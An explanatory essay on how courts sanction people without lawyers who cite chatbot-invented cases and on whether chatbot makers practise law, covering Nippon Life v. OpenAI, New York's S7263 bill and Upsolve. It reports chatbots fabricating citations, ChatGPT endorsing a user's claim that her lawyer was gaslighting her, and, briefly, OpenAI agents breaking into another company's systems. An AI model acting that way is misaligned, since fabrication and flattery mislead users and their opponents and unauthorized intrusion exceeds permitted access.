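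Judges had applied the 1983 rule in different ways. *Pro Se Litigants* (1993), a law review comment from the year of the revision, found that some courts still looked for bad faith, while others made allowance for a person's lack of a lawyer when deciding whether they had broken the rule. A third group considered it only when choosing the penalty, the approach the comment recommended for all courts. Its main argument was that if judges use different tests, people without lawyers can't tell what they have to do, and their opponents can't tell when to ask for sanctions.

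The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, endorsed parts of both approaches in *Warren v. Guelker* (1994). Lee Warren, a former prisoner, had sued over an alleged assault by a prison cook and answered "no" on a form asking whether he had brought other suits about the same facts. According to Prison Legal News' *Pro Se Litigants Subject to Rule 11 Sanctions*, the court held that a judge could consider his ability to pay but could not refuse to sanction him merely because he had no lawyer. But it also said a judge "must take into account a plaintiff's pro se status" when deciding whether a filing was reasonable, which holds people without lawyers to a lower duty. Alexi's *Does a sanctioned party violate Rule 11 of the Bankruptcy Code?* reproduces a 1996 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit relied on that sentence to spare a bankruptcy litigant.

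American courts have mostly held people without lawyers to the same duty as lawyers not to cite invented cases, but have penalised them more lightly. The Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, reconciled this with *Haines* in a 2025 ruling quoted in *Julien v. Arthur*. It explained that people without lawyers generally face a less stringent standard, but that "a baseline, common-sense standard" still forbids anyone to cite law that does not exist. A lower duty may therefore still apply to difficult legal questions, such as what a real case means.

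### How lenient judges have been

New York's judges have been among the more forgiving. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in a year in which they issued sanctions or warnings over fake citations or other false information. Six involved people without lawyers, and the judges were not imposing big fines on them. In one earlier appeal, *NewRez v. Morton*, a defendant cited four nonexistent cases. The judges said this should generally lead to sanctions, but let him off because he had no lawyer.

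In May 2026 a different division of the same appeals court did fine a layperson. Kevin Julien had appealed against an order giving his child's mother sole custody. In his brief he accused the trial judge of bias, and the only case he cited for that claim was fictitious. The brief still contained, in four places, bracketed instructions for the "Appellant" to fill in information. The mother spotted the fake case and asked for sanctions, including dismissal of the appeal.

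In *Julien v. Arthur*, the judges easily concluded that Julien's citation of a fabricated case was frivolous conduct, but they found the penalty harder to decide. They compared him with the defendant in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, whose papers had cited 23 fabricated cases, more than half of them after he knew about the problem. Julien had cited one, apologised and stopped, and unlike that defendant he had no lawyer. The judges fined him $250 without discussing what he could afford, and warned that a repeat might cost more.

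The judges then considered Julien's appeal without holding the fake case against him. He lost, but his appeal got more consideration than those of Kotchka and the Wilcoxes, whose judges treated all their arguments as waived.

Weeks later the same court ordered a lawyer, Michael Sanders, to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500 (Loudon, 2026). Legal training doesn't explain the whole difference in penalties. Sanders's brief also contained invented quotations and misrepresented real cases, according to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance*.

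An opponent might well object that $250 is too small a penalty for careless work. The *Julien* judges said that a sanction also serves to deter other litigants, but they gave no evidence that $250 would do so or that a larger sum would do it better. The penalty they set could rise, which answers the objection only for people who expect to be in court again.

Some rulings that look lenient have little to do with sympathy. In *In re Perkins* (2025), a man in an Oregon bankruptcy case admitted using AI to write his legal arguments. His citations included a decision that another court had since cancelled, one that said nothing like what he claimed, and one that did not exist. The judge held that he should have verified them but imposed no penalty, because the case was about to end for other reasons. *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases but court found no harm*, a post on the lawyer's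 blog Internet Cases, calls this a "no harm, no foul" approach. That approach would not help Ana if the landlord had already paid someone to look for her third case.

Judge Randolph Moss separated the two questions more clearly in a 2024 ruling in Washington, DC, described by the law firm Ropes & Gray. He said AI might be a valuable tool, particularly for people without lawyers, but warned the plaintiff that it is an abuse of the judicial system not to check whether citations are real. He still read the complaint liberally, but the federal claims failed even on that reading.

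Canadian figures also show a gap between laypeople and lawyers, but the data are hard to interpret. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Inconsistent consequences*, reviewed 177 published decisions that flagged fictitious citations or other misuse of AI. Adjudicators imposed a serious sanction, such as a costs order or a struck filing, in 15.3% of cases involving people without lawyers and 44.4% of those involving represented parties. They did nothing in 60 of the 177 cases and gave a warning in 82.

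Part of the gap may come from whether people appear in courts or tribunals. Courts imposed serious sanctions in 37.8% of decisions, and administrative tribunals in only 6.8%. If people without lawyers are more often in tribunals, they would receive serious sanctions less often overall even if each body treated everyone alike. Some serious sanctions, such as referral to a professional regulator, also apply only to lawyers. Macintosh Zheng thinks an experienced lawyer and a layperson who unknowingly relied on a flawed tool deserve different treatment, but he mainly wants the treatment to be predictable.

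The outcome isn't predictable in the United States either. In response to laypeople's AI errors, one state appeal court ordered a dismissal, another awarded thousands of dollars in legal fees and a third gave only a warning, according to Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026).

A British tribunal had already dealt with the problem in 2023. In *Harber v HMRC*, Felicity Harber appealed against a penalty for failing to notify the tax authority that she owed tax on a property sale. She submitted summaries of nine tribunal decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won with similar excuses, and said that a friend in a solicitor's office had provided them. None was genuine. The tribunal accepted that she did not know this or how to check the cases on legal websites. She lost her appeal on the real law, but the tribunal did not penalise her for the citations. It did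 say that invented judgments cause harm by wasting public money and delaying other people's cases.

The tribunal was unusually sympathetic to laypeople's difficulty in checking AI output. American judges tend to assume that a layperson who can use a chatbot can also look up a case. The same British tribunal, the First-tier Tribunal, was still reluctant to end a layperson's case in January 2026, when the judge in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* refused the tax authority's request to strike out a self-represented man's appeal. The dispute involved inaccurate use of AI.

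### A warning before a fine

The simplest alternative to a fine is a warning with a deadline. The judge would tell Ana that nobody can find her third case and give her, say, 21 days to withdraw or replace it. If she did, she would pay nothing.

Rule 11's safe harbor already provides this grace period, but only when an opponent complains. According to the 1993 committee note, judges acting on their own initiative need not offer it because the committee expected them to do so only when conduct was close to contempt of court. An honest first mistake with a chatbot is far from contempt, so the case for denying the grace period looks weak. The committee also told judges to take into account any correction made after they raise the problem. A sympathetic judge can therefore provide most of the benefit of a grace period without a change in the rule.

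Permission to replace the argument would matter most to appellants. If the Arizona judges had struck Kotchka's fake cases and given him three weeks to find real ones, he might still have lost, but on the merits of his arguments. Someone would have had to pay his sister's lawyers to answer a second brief, though.

In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, propose a more detailed scheme for lawyers. Judges would rate each case high, medium or low on four things: the harm done, the filer's culpability, how quickly and honestly the filer corrected the error, and the need for deterrence. Low ratings would lead to a corrected filing, a written warning, training or payment of the opponent's fees, and high ratings to removal from the case or professional discipline.

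The lower penalties would suit Ana well enough. But she isn't a lawyer, so a court can't suspend her from practice, and a judge who wanted something harsher than a fine would probably have to dismiss her case or strike her defence. She could lose her home as a result. The scheme would need intermediate steps for laypeople, such as requiring them to include copies of every cited case with their next filing.

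Courts have sometimes been more lenient with lawyers who had not been warned about AI errors. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, only reprimanded a lawyer who had filed erroneous citations and misleading summaries, because it had not previously cautioned the bar about unchecked AI research. One judge dissented, thinking no warning was necessary. If the lack of a warning can reduce a trained lawyer's penalty, it is hard to see why it should not also reduce the penalty for a tenant without a lawyer.

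Leniency of this kind would suit Emmert's cynical litigant, who expects nothing worse than a telling-off. But someone who cites another fake case after a warning can no longer say that they didn't know, and a judge can then fairly impose a serious penalty. Kimmel, for example, paid for false citations that he filed after a warning. However, a judge in one county may not know that a judge in another has already warned the same person, and the landlord has already lost the $1,000 by the time Ana gets her first warning.

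### Fines that depend on income

A fixed fine hurts people on low incomes much more than people on high ones. A $250 fine would be about 1% of a month's salary for Panas, but 25% of a month's income for someone living on $1,000 a month.

The 1993 note lets federal judges adjust penalties for a person's ability to pay, and the committee suggested that partial repayment of an opponent's fees might be enough to deter a person of modest means. A judge could ask the filer for a statement of income, like the one people submit for a fee waiver, and set an amount that would hurt the filer without ruining them.

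Checking the statement takes time, though, and a court might spend more on setting a $100 fine than the fine brings in. A person with no spare income would owe almost nothing, which leaves the judge with warnings and dismissal. Setting fines by what a person can pay can also conflict with another factor on the committee's list, deterring other people, because a sum that frightens one poor tenant may look trivial to everyone else who reads the ruling.

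Income is also a poor guide to legal knowledge. Panas had no lawyer but earned more than many lawyers do. To account for both, a judge has to consider training when judging blame and income when setting the amount, which is roughly what the 1993 note allows.

### Catching the fake case earlier

Courts could also try to stop invented cases from reaching a judge. Software could compare each citation in a new filing with a database of decisions, and return or flag the filing if one had no match. Ana would learn that afternoon that her third case had no match, before the landlord had spent anything. Macintosh Zheng, who has asked how courts might build in such checks, is developing a citation checker called CaseCheck and so has an interest in the answer.

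This would catch many of the errors that courts now complain about. Of the 177 Canadian decisions he reviewed, 151 involved cases that do not exist. But published decisions include only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is much easier to notice than a real one that the filer has misread.

A citation checker could pass very bad arguments. Slaw describes a condominium dispute in British Columbia in which a man without a lawyer relied on six sections of the province's property law. All six existed, but none said what he claimed. Software that only checked whether the sections existed would have approved every one, and he might reasonably have taken that to mean his argument was sound. A checker might also reject genuine decisions missing from its database, which would be a serious problem for someone filing on the last day.

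Free access to case law is less ambitious, and much of it already exists. Google Scholar and CourtListener, for instance, let Americans search many decisions without paying. But people often do not know that these sites exist or how to use them, as the tribunal recognised in Harber's case. Free databases also have gaps, so a failed search does not always mean that a case is fake.

Courts can supply some of that knowledge in a notice when someone files their first paper. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* urges people without lawyers to be cautious with tools such as ChatGPT, holds them responsible for the accuracy of their citations, and warns that they could lose their lawsuit. It then quotes Rule 11, which is hard for a beginner to understand. A more useful notice would name a free database and include a picture showing where to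 type the volume and page of a citation.

Notices are easy to provide, but Hinkley's account suggests that their effect is limited, because someone who is sure the chatbot has given them the answer has little reason to read a warning about wrong answers. Still, a person who received a notice will find it harder to avoid blame later by pleading ignorance.

### Telling the court about AI

Some courts want people to say when they have used AI. The federal court for northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation. The judge and the opponent then know which papers to check with extra care.

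Disclosure rules depend on people admitting that they used AI. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) notes that undisclosed use usually goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. Disclosure may also make a judge suspicious of a careful litigant who used a chatbot only to fix grammar. New York's new court rule of June 2026, by contrast, permits AI and does not require anyone to disclose it, although individual judges may add their own requirements.

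Other rules require a certificate that someone has checked the authorities, whatever tool produced them. In Ontario, lawyers must state in every factum (a written legal argument) that they are satisfied the authorities are authentic, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *AI legal ethics case Ko v. Li* explains. R Street thinks such rules are redundant for lawyers, who already have a duty to cite accurately. The rules make more sense for laypeople, many of whom will learn about that duty from the certificate.

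But a badly written certificate can require something a layperson cannot provide. A judge at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has required both lawyers and people without them to certify that "human attorneys or paralegals" have checked any AI-drafted text, according to wording quoted by Ropes & Gray. Under a literal reading, Ana would have to hire a professional to be allowed to use the free tool. A person who signs a certificate without understanding it also faces more risk, because an honest mistake about a case then becomes a false statement to the court as well.

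Canada has tried disclosure rules, costs orders and dismissals to deter fictitious citations, yet CBA National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* reports that the problem is getting worse. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 such citations between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. This doesn't prove that the measures failed, because many more people may have been using chatbots by the end of the period.

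### Assistants run by the courts

A court could offer its own chatbot instead of warning people about other chatbots. It would answer from the court's forms and rules and a collection of real decisions, with a link to each source. Ana could ask when a landlord's failure to make repairs excuses a tenant from paying rent, then open the cases it cited. Thomson Reuters' *Guiding self-represented litigants* describes purpose-built court tools as safer than general chatbots but says they need development and extensive testing. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and sells AI products to lawyers and courts, so it has a commercial interest here too.

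Many courts are poorly equipped to build an AI tool for people without lawyers. R Street reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year, only 17% were using generative AI, and 70% still prohibited employees from using AI tools for court business. Private developers have moved faster. Slaw's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025) cites a 2023 count of 118 digital tools in Canada for people handling legal problems themselves, though not all of them use AI.

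A court can tell Ana which form to use and when to file it without taking sides. But if its assistant suggests her best defence, the landlord may reasonably complain that the court is helping his opponent. Limiting the assistant to forms and deadlines would avoid that complaint, but Ana would still have to find the cases she needs elsewhere, probably by using the chatbot that invented one.

Even a well-tested assistant on the court's own website would sometimes be wrong, and a judge could hardly fine Ana for relying on a case it had given her. She might then ask why she should be fined for relying on a company's chatbot that made the same mistake.

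## Who may give legal advice, and whether chatbot makers should answer for it

American states let people handle their own cases without a licence, but Kalish points out that this exemption covers only the litigants. A neighbour who picked out Ana's defence and wrote it up for her, as the chatbot did, could be guilty of the unauthorized practice of law, even if the help was free. A lawsuit in Chicago and a bill in New York both concern whether a company is also practising law without authorization when its software does this. Neither had settled the question by late 2026.

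### What the licensing rules forbid

States did not always tightly restrict who could practise law. In 1842 New Hampshire gave that right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In an 1841 case Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the licensing statute protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century companies began doing legal paperwork without lawyers, which gave the profession a commercial reason to want the rules enforced. People still argue about whether the rules mainly protect litigants or lawyers' business.

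Definitions of legal practice are broad. Illinois courts still use one from 1933, which covers drafting court papers and legal documents of all kinds and, in general, "all advice to clients" on matters connected with the law. Taken literally, that might cover a bank clerk who explains a mortgage form. In practice, regulators and court staff distinguish legal information from legal advice. Anyone may tell Ana how many days she has to answer an eviction suit. But telling her to plead a particular defence because her landlord ignored three repair requests is legal advice, since it applies the law to her facts.

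Courts have generally treated legal self-help books as information rather than legal advice. In 1967 New York's highest court refused to suppress *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestselling book of forms by Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer. Dacey had no personal relationship with his readers and did not advise any of them about a particular problem. Software that asks questions and fills in a form is harder to classify. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri let customers pursue a claim against LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, because the company did more than sell them a blank form.

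A chatbot's answer resembles both the book and the neighbour. The company offers the chatbot to anyone, and no employee reads Ana's question before she gets a reply. But the reply is about her flat and her landlord. If a person had written it, few people would dispute that it was legal advice.

Depending on the state, the state supreme court, the bar (the lawyers' licensing body), the attorney general or local prosecutors may enforce the rules. Penalties range from an order to stop to a criminal conviction. These bodies rely heavily on complaints, and a person pleased with a chatbot's answer has no reason to complain.

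### Why the maker might be the right one to pay

The traditional argument for licensing is that clients can't judge the quality of legal advice. Someone who loses a case may never learn whether the advice was bad, since good arguments also lose. Under licensing, advisers are therefore tested before any client is at risk. Ana had the same difficulty judging her chatbot's advice, because the case it invented looked just like the two real ones.

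A second argument, from the economics of accidents, puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand turned this idea into a formula, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that one legal answer in a thousand leads someone to cite a fake case in a court filing, which costs an opponent $1,000. The expected loss is $1 per answer, so a chatbot maker would be careless if it could have prevented the error by looking up every citation in an answer for less than $1 and didn't.

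The formula counts against Ana too. If one in ten of her chatbot's citations on narrow questions were fake, leaving the third case unchecked carried an expected loss of $100, and looking it up would have taken a few minutes if she was still at the library. So both she and the company could have prevented the error with reasonable effort. But the company can build the check once for all its users, including those who have never heard that chatbots invent cases. Accident law often divides a loss between two careless parties, and that seems the natural result here.

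To stop chatbots from misdescribing decisions as well, makers would have to check whether each decision supports the point it is cited for, which is much harder than checking that the decision exists. A company liable for every legal error might find it cheaper to stop answering legal questions.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues for a stricter test that does not depend on errors. It proposes that designers build into the system an "uncrossable threshold" between giving legal information and practising law. A chatbot that gave tailored advice would fail this test even if it carried a disclaimer and the advice was accurate. The rule is clear, but it would also have stopped the chatbot from finding Ana's two real cases and connecting them to her repairs.

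### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The Chicago lawsuit comes from the dispute between Graciela Dela Torre and her disability insurer. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed its complaint against OpenAI on March 4, 2026, and most of what follows is Nippon's account.

Dela Torre had claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon paid for about two years, stopped in November 2021, saying she was no longer disabled, and later settled her lawsuit. After her lawyer told her the case could not be reopened, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

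She had already started a second suit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon says that after her first motion in the old case, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements there. It says she filed 44 motions and similar papers in the new case, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. After Nippon's lawyer was hurt in an accident and got extra time to respond, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries.

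One of Dela Torre's court papers cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision about arbitration by a federal court in South Carolina. The volume and page lead to an unrelated case about overtime pay. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, it gave the same false citation and a summary. That is good evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT, although a chatbot with web access might have found it in Dela Torre's own filing. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled that case.

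The insurer makes three claims:

| Claim | What the law requires | What Nippon says OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | Knowing about a contract and intentionally getting someone to break it | Learned of the settlement from Dela Torre's chats and encouraged her to challenge it |
| Abuse of process | Using court procedures for an improper purpose, or knowingly helping someone do so | Drafted papers that she filed to harass the insurer |
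| Unauthorized practice of law | Practising without an Illinois licence | Gave her legal advice and research and wrote her court papers |

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. If that order covered everything the complaint calls legal practice, it would affect every Illinois tenant who asks ChatGPT about an eviction.

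In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judges in her cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. It added that users agree not to treat the chatbot's answers as a substitute for professional advice. According to the summary in Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse the tool.

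The argument that ChatGPT is not a person does little for OpenAI's defence, because Nippon is suing the company. Kalish reports that Nippon argued in its reply brief that a company is responsible for its product. The licensing claim depends on whether OpenAI practises law by supplying a program that does what lawyers do.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about intent, which the interference claim requires. Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, but a company does not ordinarily know everything customers type into its software. Nippon replies that OpenAI monitors chats and trained the model to behave as it did. Nippon has also filed OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. In a statement about that incident, OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal. Nippon says this contradicts the idea that the program merely predicts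 words. Perhaps it does, but a program can pursue a goal persistently without its maker intending Dela Torre to break the settlement.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while denying that it can give legal advice. He also notes that Nippon did not use a 1917 Illinois statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, which seems the obvious one to use against OpenAI. Nippon relied instead on an older act for unlicensed individuals. If it loses the licensing claim for that reason, the question under the 1917 statute will remain open.

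Causation will also be hard to prove. Nippon argues that a layperson with bad hands and elbows could never have filed so much without ChatGPT. This argument fits poorly with Nippon's decision to stop paying her on the ground that she was not disabled, but the basic point is plausible, because a chatbot makes the fiftieth motion as easy to write as the first.

The case was still pending in October 2026. Even if Nippon won completely, the ruling might not settle much about liability for fabricated citations, because Nippon identifies only one in its complaint, and nearly all of the $300,000 it claims comes from the number of filings and the attempt to undo a settlement. A judge could hold OpenAI liable for encouraging Dela Torre without giving Ana's landlord a claim over one invented case in an otherwise reasonable defence.

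### Disclaimers and advertising

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to bar using its products for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America presents this as a new ban and treats the delay in adopting it as evidence that OpenAI had tolerated unlicensed legal help. OpenAI said at the time that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would behave as before. Its earlier policies contained a similar restriction for businesses that built products on its models.

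Whichever account is right, a usage policy binds users but does not make the software refuse anything. A company can forbid tailored legal advice in its terms while its chatbot keeps giving it. If something goes wrong, the company can argue that a user such as Ana broke the terms, even though she probably never read them.

Regulators can act when a company advertises its product as a lawyer. DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", offered to generate legal documents and help customers sue without a lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The agency's order, made final in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop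 claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

The agency penalised DoNotPay for its advertising, so it did not need to show that any document was defective or that any customer had lost a case. A company that warns users that its chatbot is not a lawyer and can make mistakes is therefore fairly safe from a similar action, even if its answers are worse than DoNotPay's.

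### New York's bill

The original version of *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025) would have barred a chatbot's operator from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill covered law, medicine and many other professions. A person who suffered a loss could have sued the operator for it, and recovered legal fees if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not have protected the operator.

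Under this version, if a New York court had fined Ana over the invented case, she might have sued the chatbot's operator for the amount. The text allowed "a person" to sue, not just a user, so her landlord might also have tried to recover his $1,000. Both would have had to show that the chatbot had done something only a lawyer may do.

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez described a narrower problem than her bill addressed. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) wrote about chatbots that falsely claim to hold a licence, and said that people should be able to seek damages from them just as the law punishes a human impostor. But a chatbot could violate the bill's original text without impersonating anyone. *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article, accepted that a chatbot with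 a made-up bar number is a real consumer problem but objected that the bill left courts to guess where lawful information ends. Nicastro (2026) warned that New Yorkers in legal trouble might soon find it impossible to consult a chatbot.

A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but objected to covering so many professions at once, including interior design. The committee wanted legislators to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most directly at stake. It noted that other states had often begun with mental health.

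In May 2026 the senators rewrote the bill. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would now bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional. Operators would not be liable if a user deliberately got round their safeguards. The senators also removed the provision for private lawsuits, and the attorney general would enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

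The rewrite removes the vagueness by dropping most of the original purpose. Ana's chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer, so its operator would owe nothing for the case the chatbot invented. If it had claimed to be one, any penalty would go to the state, although the attorney general could ask the court for other remedies.

Both versions also exempt developers that license their technology to someone else. OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT because it runs the service itself. But if a tenants' charity built a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the charity would be responsible as the operator. The cheapest-precaution argument implies that OpenAI should be responsible instead, at least for errors that come from the model.

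The bill has stalled in the Senate Rules Committee. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went there on June 5, 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still listed it there in November. It will lapse when the two-year session ends unless the legislature acts first.

### The case for letting non-lawyers advise

Critics of the licensing rules think they mostly protect lawyers from competition. Deborah Rhode, a Stanford law professor, surveyed the people who enforced the rules and reported in 1981 that few of their cases began with an injured customer. Lawyers and bar associations complained much more often. The evidence is old, and injured customers may not know whom to tell, but the lack of complaints from them makes it hard to argue that the rules protect the public.

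Critics also argue that most of the people the rules protect would never have hired a lawyer, so banning free advice from non-lawyers will not send them to a firm they can't afford.

Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people in debt, put this argument before the federal courts. It wanted to train volunteers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued by debt collectors and help them fill in the state's one-page answer form. The volunteers would be applying the law to individual cases without a licence, so Upsolve and John Udo-Okon, a South Bronx pastor who planned to volunteer, sued to stop the state from prosecuting them. They relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

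Their lawyer, Robert McNamara of the Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm, argued that "the government can't make it illegal to give people advice". In 2022 Judge Paul Crotty largely agreed. He held that New York's rules restricted speech based on its content and so had to pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. He barred the state from acting against the programme while the case continued.

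The Second Circuit reversed that decision in September 2025. In its opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to Upsolve's petition to the Supreme Court, the court agreed that the rules regulate speech when the state applies them to these volunteers. But it considered the rules content-neutral and therefore subject only to intermediate scrutiny. That easier test requires a state to show that a rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The case went back to the trial court, which ruled for New York, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in March 2026.

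The Pro Bono Institute's *Setback for Justice Advocates in Upsolve Litigation* called the appeal ruling discouraging for New Yorkers who had hoped to use the service. *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry, Greenberg and Xenos, 2026) urged the Supreme Court to take the case and questioned how a law can be neutral about content if it applies only when someone talks about a particular topic.

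The groups on each side of the Upsolve case make it hard to dismiss the rules as a way to protect lawyers' business. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, backed Upsolve, as did the National Center for Access to Justice and some libertarian groups. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that civil legal services organisations, consumer law experts and other civil rights groups backed the state. Legal aid offices already have more applicants than they can help and would lose few paying customers to pastors who help people fill in forms, so they presumably backed the state because they thought bad advice would hurt the people they serve.

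Upsolve's case concerns advice given by people. A chatbot maker would first have to persuade a court that the program's output is speech and that someone with constitutional rights, either the company or the user who wants to read the output, is entitled to object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death, was not prepared to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also let product-defect claims proceed. If legal answers are a product, the maker may lose the constitutional argument and face product-defect claims, which are a more dangerous kind of lawsuit.

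### Exemptions and supervised trials

Texas settled the question for an earlier generation of software. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, which asked users questions and filled in documents such as wills and leases. The legislature changed the law within months, and an appeals court lifted the ban. Since then, selling or publishing legal software has not counted as practising law in Texas as long as the product clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice.

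The wording of Texas's 1999 exemption is broad enough that a chatbot could plausibly qualify, although legislators at the time were thinking of programs with fixed questions and forms. Texas makes a disclaimer the condition of the exemption, while under both versions of the New York bill a disclaimer would not protect the operator. The Texas approach is cheap and easy to apply, but it lets a company avoid the licensing rules by adding one sentence, however often its product is wrong. The exemption does not rule out claims under other laws.

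Utah's supreme court took a more careful approach in 2020, when it opened a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets businesses depart from the usual rules in exchange for supervision. Firms owned by non-lawyers can apply, as can services that use non-lawyers or software. Those admitted report to a court office, which watches for three kinds of harm: a customer gets a poor legal result, gives up rights through ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary or unsuitable service. The office has reported roughly one harm-related complaint for every several thousand services.

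That is somewhat reassuring, but customers can complain only about harm they notice, and licensing exists to solve that problem. Lawyers also took part in much of the work, so we can learn little from the figures about software that answers on its own. All three kinds of harm are harms to customers, so if Ana had used a service in the sandbox, her landlord's wasted $1,000 would not have counted.

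In 2025 a policy group run by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute urged states to modernise their unauthorized practice rules to allow AI tools. A state could copy Texas and exempt any tool with a suitable warning, or it could certify tools one by one. To certify a chatbot, it might test it on several hundred typical housing and debt problems, publish how often it invents or misdescribes cases, and repeat the test whenever the maker changes the model. Models change every few months, so the tests would need a permanent staff. Most people would probably keep using whichever general chatbot they already had, certified or not, unless the law gave them a reason to switch, such as a lighter penalty for those who had relied on a certified tool.

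### Compared with a lawyer, or with nothing

Much of the disagreement depends on what each side compares the chatbot with. It looks careless compared with a lawyer, who would have read Ana's third case, or failed to find it, before filing. But it looks very useful compared with no help, since Ana might then have filed nothing, and a tenant who doesn't answer usually loses automatically. Studies of hotlines, clinics and full representation can partly show how much people gain from partial help.

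Some people who ask a chatbot for legal help already have a lawyer, though. Dela Torre's lawyer correctly told her that the release she had signed ended her claim, but the chatbot's advice replaced the lawyer's. A rule that helps people with no alternative will also help people who dislike the correct advice they already have, and a company can't easily tell the two groups apart.

It also leaves out the opponent. Ana may be better off with a chatbot that is right two times out of three, but her landlord would have been better off if she had filed nothing. He would have won without having to justify his claim, and he would have avoided paying to search for an imaginary case, which nobody should have to do. Supporters of open access tend to count the gain to users, while companies in Nippon's position count the cost to themselves. A fair assessment has to include both, without treating the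 loss of an easy win as a harm.

Many lawyers carry malpractice insurance, which can compensate a client whose case they ruin, although few states require it. People who rely on a free chatbot have no comparable protection. If chatbot makers had to pay for errors, they could spread the cost across millions of users through slightly higher prices, as insurers do. But free services would be the most likely to shrink, and people without money depend on them most.

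However, malpractice insurance is a poor model for compensating the landlord, because it mainly covers losses to clients and policies commonly exclude court sanctions. Even when a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent gets paid only if a judge orders it. A certification scheme could do better by requiring makers to contribute to a fund that pays opponents a fixed amount for each invented case. The payments would need to be small and simple to claim, because a dispute over who caused a $1,000 loss could easily cost more than $1,000.

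### Why the person who signs pays first

A judge can penalise Ana because she is a party to the case and, by signing the paper, became subject to Rule 11 or its state equivalent. Nobody has to start a new lawsuit or prove how much the error cost. The same judge has no ordinary way to make the company pay, because it signed nothing and is not in the case.

The landlord would have to sue the company separately, and the law is against him. The unauthorized practice rules mostly provide for orders, contempt and prosecution, not compensation for the opposing party. Claims for carelessness or a defective product usually cover injuries and damaged property, and American courts are reluctant to extend them to a stranger's purely financial loss. The company would also argue that the real cause was Ana's decision to file the case without checking it.

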